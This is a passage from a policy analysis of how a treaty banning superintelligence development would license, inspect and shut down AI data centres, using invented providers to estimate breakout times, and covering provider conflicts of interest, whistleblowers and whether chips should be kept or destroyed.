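Singapore has decided to license large data centers of every kind, though it has no license specific to AI data centers. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7. A data center that uses at least 3 megawatts for computing equipment will need a license that sets energy-efficiency standards. One that uses at least 10 megawatts will also need a second license, which requires physical and digital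 security, recovery plans and reports of serious incidents. Cloud companies with average revenue of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore will need the second license too. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 or so data centers are large enough to need the second license. Tarnmoor's 75 servers draw at most 765 kilowatts, so its hall alone would need neither license, although the landlord's building might. The lower licensing threshold equals about 2,350 H100s, nearly 150 times the draft's limit. The law also doesn't cover what the chips compute.

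Singapore would save time in setting up monitoring because it will already have a regulator with power over the big operators, and the government has yet to write the detailed rules. Those rules could make a chip inventory a license condition at large sites, and a separate law could cover smaller clusters. Some members of Parliament worried that the new requirements would drive investment to neighboring countries. That objection would be weaker against a ban that applied equally in Malaysia.

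If Tarnmoor's 600 chips had to move to a larger site in Johor, across the strait, Malaysia would become the host state. Singapore would remove the chips from its register when Malaysia added them.

### American conditions on data centers abroad

In October 2024, BIS created a validated end-user program under which foreign data centers can open their records to American officials. Under BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, an approved site can receive advanced chips without a license for each shipment. In return, its operator accepts on-site reviews and reports twice a year on its stock of chips, how it is using them, and who its customers are. The operator may not pass the chips to anyone else in the country. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the host government must also assure the U.S. government that the technology will be "safe and secure".

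These reports contain much of what a declared site would have to disclose under a ban. But the program is voluntary, its inspectors all work for one government, and the main penalty for breaking the rules is losing access to further chips. It also excludes countries under a US arms embargo, so no site in China can take part.

The present status of the Data Center VEU program is unclear. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided approved companies into two classes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. "Universal" users, from the United States and certain allies, could build almost anywhere with a single approval, while "national" users needed approval for specified locations. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026, still included both classes, more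 than a year after BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November repeal removed most of that rule, according to Morrison Foerster, so the two classes are presumably gone. The original program is older than the Diffusion Rule and could survive without them. A company planning a site abroad would want BIS to confirm the program's status before ordering chips.

Washington has negotiated separate terms in the Gulf. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and American companies are to operate the data centers. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and to invest in data centers in the United States. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000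 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each company's allowance is more than 2,000 times the draft's limit of 16 H100s, even before accounting for the GB300's greater performance.

In 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a more favored group of countries. But it allowed AI chip sales there only to approved entities, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains.

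The United States imposed these conditions largely to keep China away from the chips. G42 had already sold its stakes in Chinese companies and begun removing Huawei equipment to reassure Washington. If the Emirates joined the ban, a Chinese inspector would have a right to enter the halls that house the chips. The campus agreements would need an exception to allow this, and Emirati officials might question whether removing the Huawei equipment had been worthwhile.

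### The objection to a ban run by two powers

A government such as India's or Germany's could reasonably ask why it should admit American and Chinese inspectors when, at first, only the United States and China would vote on the rules. India has always refused to sign the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. The AI ban would be fairer in one way, because its limits on training would also bind the United States and China.

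Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Executive Council because it reflects existing power and because fewer parties can change the rules faster. They expect it to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They also propose technical help for poorer countries, with richer ones sharing the cost.

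The value of this offer depends on what a country already has. For a country in the Compute Desert, time on the coalition's chips would be new. Germany and Singapore already have data centers, so "continued use" benefits them only compared with losing their supply of chips, which the coalition would threaten if they refused. The better argument for them is the original one, that a superintelligence built elsewhere would kill their people too. They could want a ban for that reason and still object to having no vote on it.

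Two changes would make the terms easier to accept. Each host state could have its own inspector at every site on its territory and receive everything the technical body learns there. The EU could also inspect jointly with the technical body, as its Euratom inspectors already do with the IAEA at nuclear sites. Neither change would weaken the American and Chinese checks.

The MIRI team names Taiwan as a key participant because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors. But China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory and would resist letting it sign as a state, while Taiwan would be unlikely to let Beijing declare Taiwanese data centers. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member. A similar arrangement for AI chips could avoid both problems.

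### Containing the states that stay out

The MIRI team argues that a ban can work even if some countries don't join. Its members would control the chips, the factories that make them and access to the cloud, so a country outside the ban could not train a dangerous model in a reasonable time. This argument is strongest for new chips. American companies design most of them, and TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory these chips need. A country outside the ban would have to reproduce this whole supply chain, and even China is making slow progress on that.

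The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. At 50% utilization with 8-bit arithmetic, an outsider with only 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the Strict Threshold in 12 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times larger and about fifty times the size of GPT-4's, would take much longer:

| H100-equivalents outside the ban | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years |
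| 100,000 | 117 days |
| 200,000 | 59 days |

The bottom row is only 1% of the capacity that existed in the world at the end of 2025.

Every cluster in the table is large enough for an outsider to exceed the Strict Threshold. Containment can stop only much larger runs, and only in countries with few chips. The MIRI team accepts part of this, calling it "vital" that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. China matters most, because it makes its own chips and could sell them to other outsiders. The Gulf states would rank close behind if their campuses grow as planned.

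The MIRI team also expects an outsider's chips to wear out and become obsolete, but this would take too long to help much. Even at an assumed and fairly high failure rate of 9% a year, about 3,900 of 10,000 chips would still work after ten years, enough to reach the Strict Threshold in three days. An outsider that wants to train one model also has less reason to care about obsolescence, because old chips become obsolete mainly when competitors have better ones.

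Better algorithms would help countries outside the ban. If the FLOP needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, a country with 1,000 chips could match the capability of today's 10^27 FLOP run by waiting three years and then training for a little over one, instead of training for 32 years. The MIRI team replies that a country with little computing power would take many years to make such progress on its own. That seems right if the ban also slows research elsewhere, since the past rate came from a large worldwide industry with plenty of chips for experiments. The team also worries that a few researchers moving to an outside state could speed up that state's work considerably.

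Control of cloud access is more dependable. A customer from an outside state who rents chips in Frankfurt is using chips that Germany has declared, so the FLOP limits apply to that customer's run as they do to Velden's. Members could refuse such customers altogether, which would add to the pressure on their governments to join. But refusal would also give the customers more reason to buy smuggled chips and build clusters that inspectors could not see. Renting them monitored chips for inference seems the better policy as long as their governments are not attempting a prohibited run. The coalition would learn something about what the customers were doing, and it could withdraw the service if their governments started such a run.

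## Stopping a prohibited run

Cutting off a customer works only if somebody does it before the run ends. At a large site, that leaves very little time.

### How fast each site could break the ban

On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use (8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization), reaching the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 H100-days. Suppose Tarnmoor, the invented provider, put all the chips at one of its sites on a single run:

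| Tarnmoor's site | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (roughly GPT-4) | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US campus, 120,000 chips | 84 seconds | 2.3 hours | 47 hours | 98 days |
| Frankfurt, 6,000 chips | 28 minutes | 47 hours | 39 days | 5.3 years |
| Singapore, 600 chips | 4.7 hours | 20 days | 13 months | 53 years |

Utilization would probably be lower on the American campus. At 10%, the campus would need about 12 hours to reach the Strict Threshold. Tarnmoor would also have to remove all its other customers first, and they would complain. A single customer with a tenth of the chips would need 23 hours.

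At 50% utilization, Colossus 2, the largest AI data center, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 11 minutes and 10^27 in about eight days.

Power meters can raise an alarm within minutes, but the draft agreement's procedures take days. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days, Tarnmoor's campus could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifty times the Strict Threshold. Scher and colleagues took this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and halved its ten-day limit, but they concede that five days may still be too long.

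Inspectors don't have to wait for a run to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval before it starts. A large training job without an approval number is therefore suspicious from the start. A sensible deadline for acting on it would depend on the number of chips. If the deadline were a quarter of the time the chips would need to reach the Strict Threshold, it would be 35 minutes for the whole American campus, 12 hours for Frankfurt and nearly six days for the 512 chips that Velden, the invented customer, rents there.

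### What 10^24 FLOP does and doesn't mean

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is Scher and colleagues' cautious guess at what is safe, and nothing special happens to a model at that point. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can download either. If a run at Tarnmoor's campus crossed the 10^24 limit using known methods, the resulting model would probably be no more dangerous than those two.

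Better methods could change that suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. "Breakout time" therefore has two meanings that are easy to confuse: the time to the legal limit, which is a matter of arithmetic, and the time to superintelligence, which nobody can calculate.

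Legally, however, exceeding the limit matters a great deal. The draft presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. Given credible evidence of such an aim, any member state may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, so a 2% error in Velden's FLOP count should not lead to a strike on Frankfurt. But the presumption applies equally to Velden's mistake and to a government racing to build superintelligence. A separate rule requiring a halt and a fine for small overruns would be safer.

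### Who can switch it off

Tarnmoor can act fastest because it controls the network and power supply of every machine it rents out. Data-center servers normally have a separate controller that lets the operator switch them off remotely, so Tarnmoor could cut off Velden's 64 servers within minutes.

Cloud contracts already let providers suspend customers, though the terms weren't written to enforce FLOP limits. Amazon's standard agreement lets it suspend customers whose use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. Google's standard terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, but allow immediate suspension if Google reasonably believes the law requires it. The biggest customers negotiate their own terms, which are mostly secret. Under a ban, every contract should allow suspension without warning, since a customer with 12,000 H100s could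 finish a prohibited run within a 24-hour notice period.

In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it for failing to remove violent posts. Amazon promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move to other servers. Parler sued, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

A provider should not help a customer move a prohibited run. Tarnmoor should first cut the customer's outside connection, because the customer could copy out a partly trained model within minutes and continue elsewhere. It should then pause the job and secure the saved models and logs for inspectors. It should switch off the power last, because doing so wipes the chips' memory, which may hold evidence of what they were doing.

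A mistaken pause would usually do little harm. Pausing Velden's run for an hour would cost it $1,280 in rent and lose any work since its last save. For large training jobs, Tarnmoor should therefore pause first and investigate afterward, and the law should protect it from lawsuits if it acts in good faith. It should be more cautious about pausing a chatbot that a hospital depends on.

If Tarnmoor won't stop the run, the host state must. Article IV requires a state that discovers an unapproved run to report and halt it, but sets no deadline. Cutting the building's grid connection may not be enough, because many data centers have batteries and diesel generators that take over within seconds, and some AI campuses generate their own power. The generators often have fuel for a day or more, and Tarnmoor's American campus could complete ten prohibited runs in a day. Officials would have to open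 the breakers inside the building.

Some of the equipment for cutting power will exist even without a ban. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centers, to install equipment that lets the grid operator curtail their power in an emergency. The law is meant to protect the grid and does not regulate what the chips compute.

Under the draft, inspectors cannot stop a training run themselves, but they can alert the Coalition Technical Body, which can order a pause. After the shutdown, inspectors can check that the meters read zero and seal the breakers.

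A remote mechanism could disable the chips even if the provider and the host state both refused to stop the run. Article VII lists "remote deactivation capabilities" that would let the Executive Council do this. But the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States could veto the shutdown of an American site. The chips would also need new features. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its GPUs had no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because hackers could exploit them.

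| Action | Possible today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider suspends the customer | Yes | The provider may not want to |
| Host state cuts the power | Partly | Backup power, or a host that is itself the violator |
| Inspectors confirm the shutdown | Not under any treaty | They can't force anyone to act |
| Remote mechanism disables the chips | Only through the operator's own controls | Stolen keys, mistakes and the Council veto |

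Scher and colleagues mention two ways around the veto. The United States and China could install kill switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. Or new chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep running, so a country that left the agreement would lose the use of them. If each permit lasted a day, a violator at Tarnmoor's campus could still perform 10^25 FLOP before it expired. Permits for a fixed amount of computation, which Aguirre proposes, would be safer.

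A permanent kill switch seems too dangerous. China could use it in a crisis over Taiwan unrelated to AI, and a false alarm could destroy $3.75 billion of chips on Tarnmoor's campus alone. A better version would let either power switch off a site for three days. The site would then restart unless the Council agreed to extend the shutdown or the host state had refused to admit inspectors.

### When the provider owns part of its customer

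Suspension by the provider is the quickest of these measures, so the provider's motives matter. Tarnmoor has little reason to protect Velden, because a prohibited run brings in only about $700,000 in rent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have far more at stake in their largest AI customers.

Amazon and Google together held 28% of Anthropic when its shares began trading on November 19 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Microsoft reported holding about 27% of OpenAI at the end of March 2026. That share may have fallen slightly since, because OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion in November (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). OpenAI also brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 30, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

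| Provider | Stake | Approximate value | Business with the developer | Provider's own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic | $161 billion | At least $110 billion, 2026–2036 | Nova |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | $147 billion | At least $121.3 billion, 2026–2033 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI | $340 billion | $10 billion in one quarter | MAI |

Amazon's stake in Anthropic would rise to 23.6% if all its convertible notes became shares. Neither Amazon nor Google can vote its shares, so neither can use them to make Anthropic obey the ban or break it. But if a reported violation reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $16 billion and Google about $15 billion, far more than a fine of a few million dollars for failing to report.

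A cloud provider can also have a conflict of interest because it competes with its customer. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns that they may gain insight into its operations that helps their own models. Google might therefore have a reason to be too strict with Anthropic, or to collect more information about its training than the ban requires. Someone other than the cloud provider should decide whether to investigate.

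Anthropic owes the amounts in the table "regardless of actual usage", which should make Google and Amazon less eager to keep it training. But the contracts might not require payment for chips that Anthropic can't legally use, and a court may have to decide whether they do.

Debt gives providers another reason to keep the chips running. Oracle announced in February 2026 that it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it by borrowing, to build data centers for customers including OpenAI. In October 2025, investors provided about $27 billion, mostly as debt, for a single Meta campus in Louisiana.

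If Tarnmoor had borrowed $2.5 billion at 9% for its American campus, it would owe about $620,000 a day in interest. During a complete shutdown, it would lose $7.2 million a day in rent and still owe the interest, and its lenders might demand early repayment. A government that ordered a shutdown could give Tarnmoor less reason to resist by promising to cover the interest if the suspicion proved false.

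### Who reports the violation

A provider should not be able to stay silent when a major customer violates the ban. The monitoring instruments could send every alarm to the provider, the host state and the technical body at the same time. If the provider still concealed evidence, the penalty should depend on the size of its stake in the customer.

If Google itself trained a prohibited model, it probably wouldn't report the run. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by classifying its computing as internal. To enforce that, outsiders would have to rely on inspectors, the company's own staff, and instruments the company doesn't control.

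A host government could order the provider and its staff to keep quiet, and it could expel the inspectors, so the agreement should treat any unexplained loss of contact with a large site as an alarm. By then it would be too late to enforce the Strict Threshold at Tarnmoor's American campus, but other countries would still have about two days before the campus finished a run the size of GPT-4's and three months before it reached 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 would reach 10^27 FLOP in about eight days.

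Article XV requires a country to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing from the agreement, and to hand over or disable its covered chips during that time. Scher and colleagues admit that this is hard to enforce and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

Whistleblowers are most useful before a run starts. A report that takes a week to reach the technical body can't stop a 2.3-hour run. But somebody must first prepare the data, test the code and clear other customers off the chips, which could take weeks. An engineer would see this work, and a technician might notice somebody bypassing a power meter.

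Article X protects employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and their families from dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation, and requires anonymous reporting channels and offers of asylum. Mistreating a whistleblower is itself a violation. The nuclear inspection system has no such protection, so informants depend on the laws of the countries they are informing on.

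Current whistleblower protections are narrower. The European Union extends its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of its AI Act. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees of AI developers, mainly those whose job is to manage catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't protect a technician at Tarnmoor.

Protection does more good when many people know the secret. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 199 authors. If each person on a project that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is

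1 − 0.99^199 ≈ 86%.

The chance that someone on a team of ten would report the run is less than 10%. A run at the Strict Threshold with published code might need no more than ten people, and a government would choose loyal ones. Paying informants could raise the chance, though Scher and colleagues warn that countries might see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

### Keeping the chips or destroying them

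Scher and colleagues take seriously the objection that, with so little time to stop a run, destroying the chips might be safer than monitoring them. If governments dismantled both the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries plenty of time to intervene.

The ban would let owners keep their chips, so people could go on using existing AI services. Countries would also have a reason to join, since members could keep chips that outsiders can't legally buy. Owners would resist less, too. A chip owner such as Tarnmoor could accept inspectors and go on renting out its chips for inference, but it would probably fight an order to destroy them in every court available.

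Destroying only some of the chips would achieve little. Suppose a government had 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025. It could reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over two days, or in nearly five days if it destroyed half of them. To stretch the time to a year, it would have to destroy more than 99% of its chips, leaving about 32,000. Factories would also have to stop making replacements, and every other member would have to accept a similarly low limit.

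The agreement could instead make the chips slower to misuse. If inspectors removed the fast links between small groups of chips, Tarnmoor would keep its chips and could still offer inference on its American campus, with some loss of efficiency. But it would have to reconnect 120,000 chips before it could use them all for one run. At five minutes per chip, 100 technicians working around the clock would need about four days to do this in view of the cameras, which would give far more warning than 2.3 hours. The draft also lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production so that countries can't stockpile chips for a sudden breakout.

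Gathering chips into large sites has a similar trade-off. Scher and colleagues favor it partly because large sites are easier to watch and disable. But 600 chips in Singapore need 20 days to reach the Strict Threshold on their own, while the same chips in a large hall could contribute to a run that takes hours. Moving small clusters to a larger site makes sense only if they are kept on separate networks there.

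The case for keeping chips also depends on inference being safe. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing models would do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgment is now out of date. By October 2026, METR was assessing how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. If running a finished model can produce better training methods, a site that only runs permitted inference can still undermine the ban. Inspectors would then have to monitor what the models were working on, and where they couldn't, switching the chips off would be safer.
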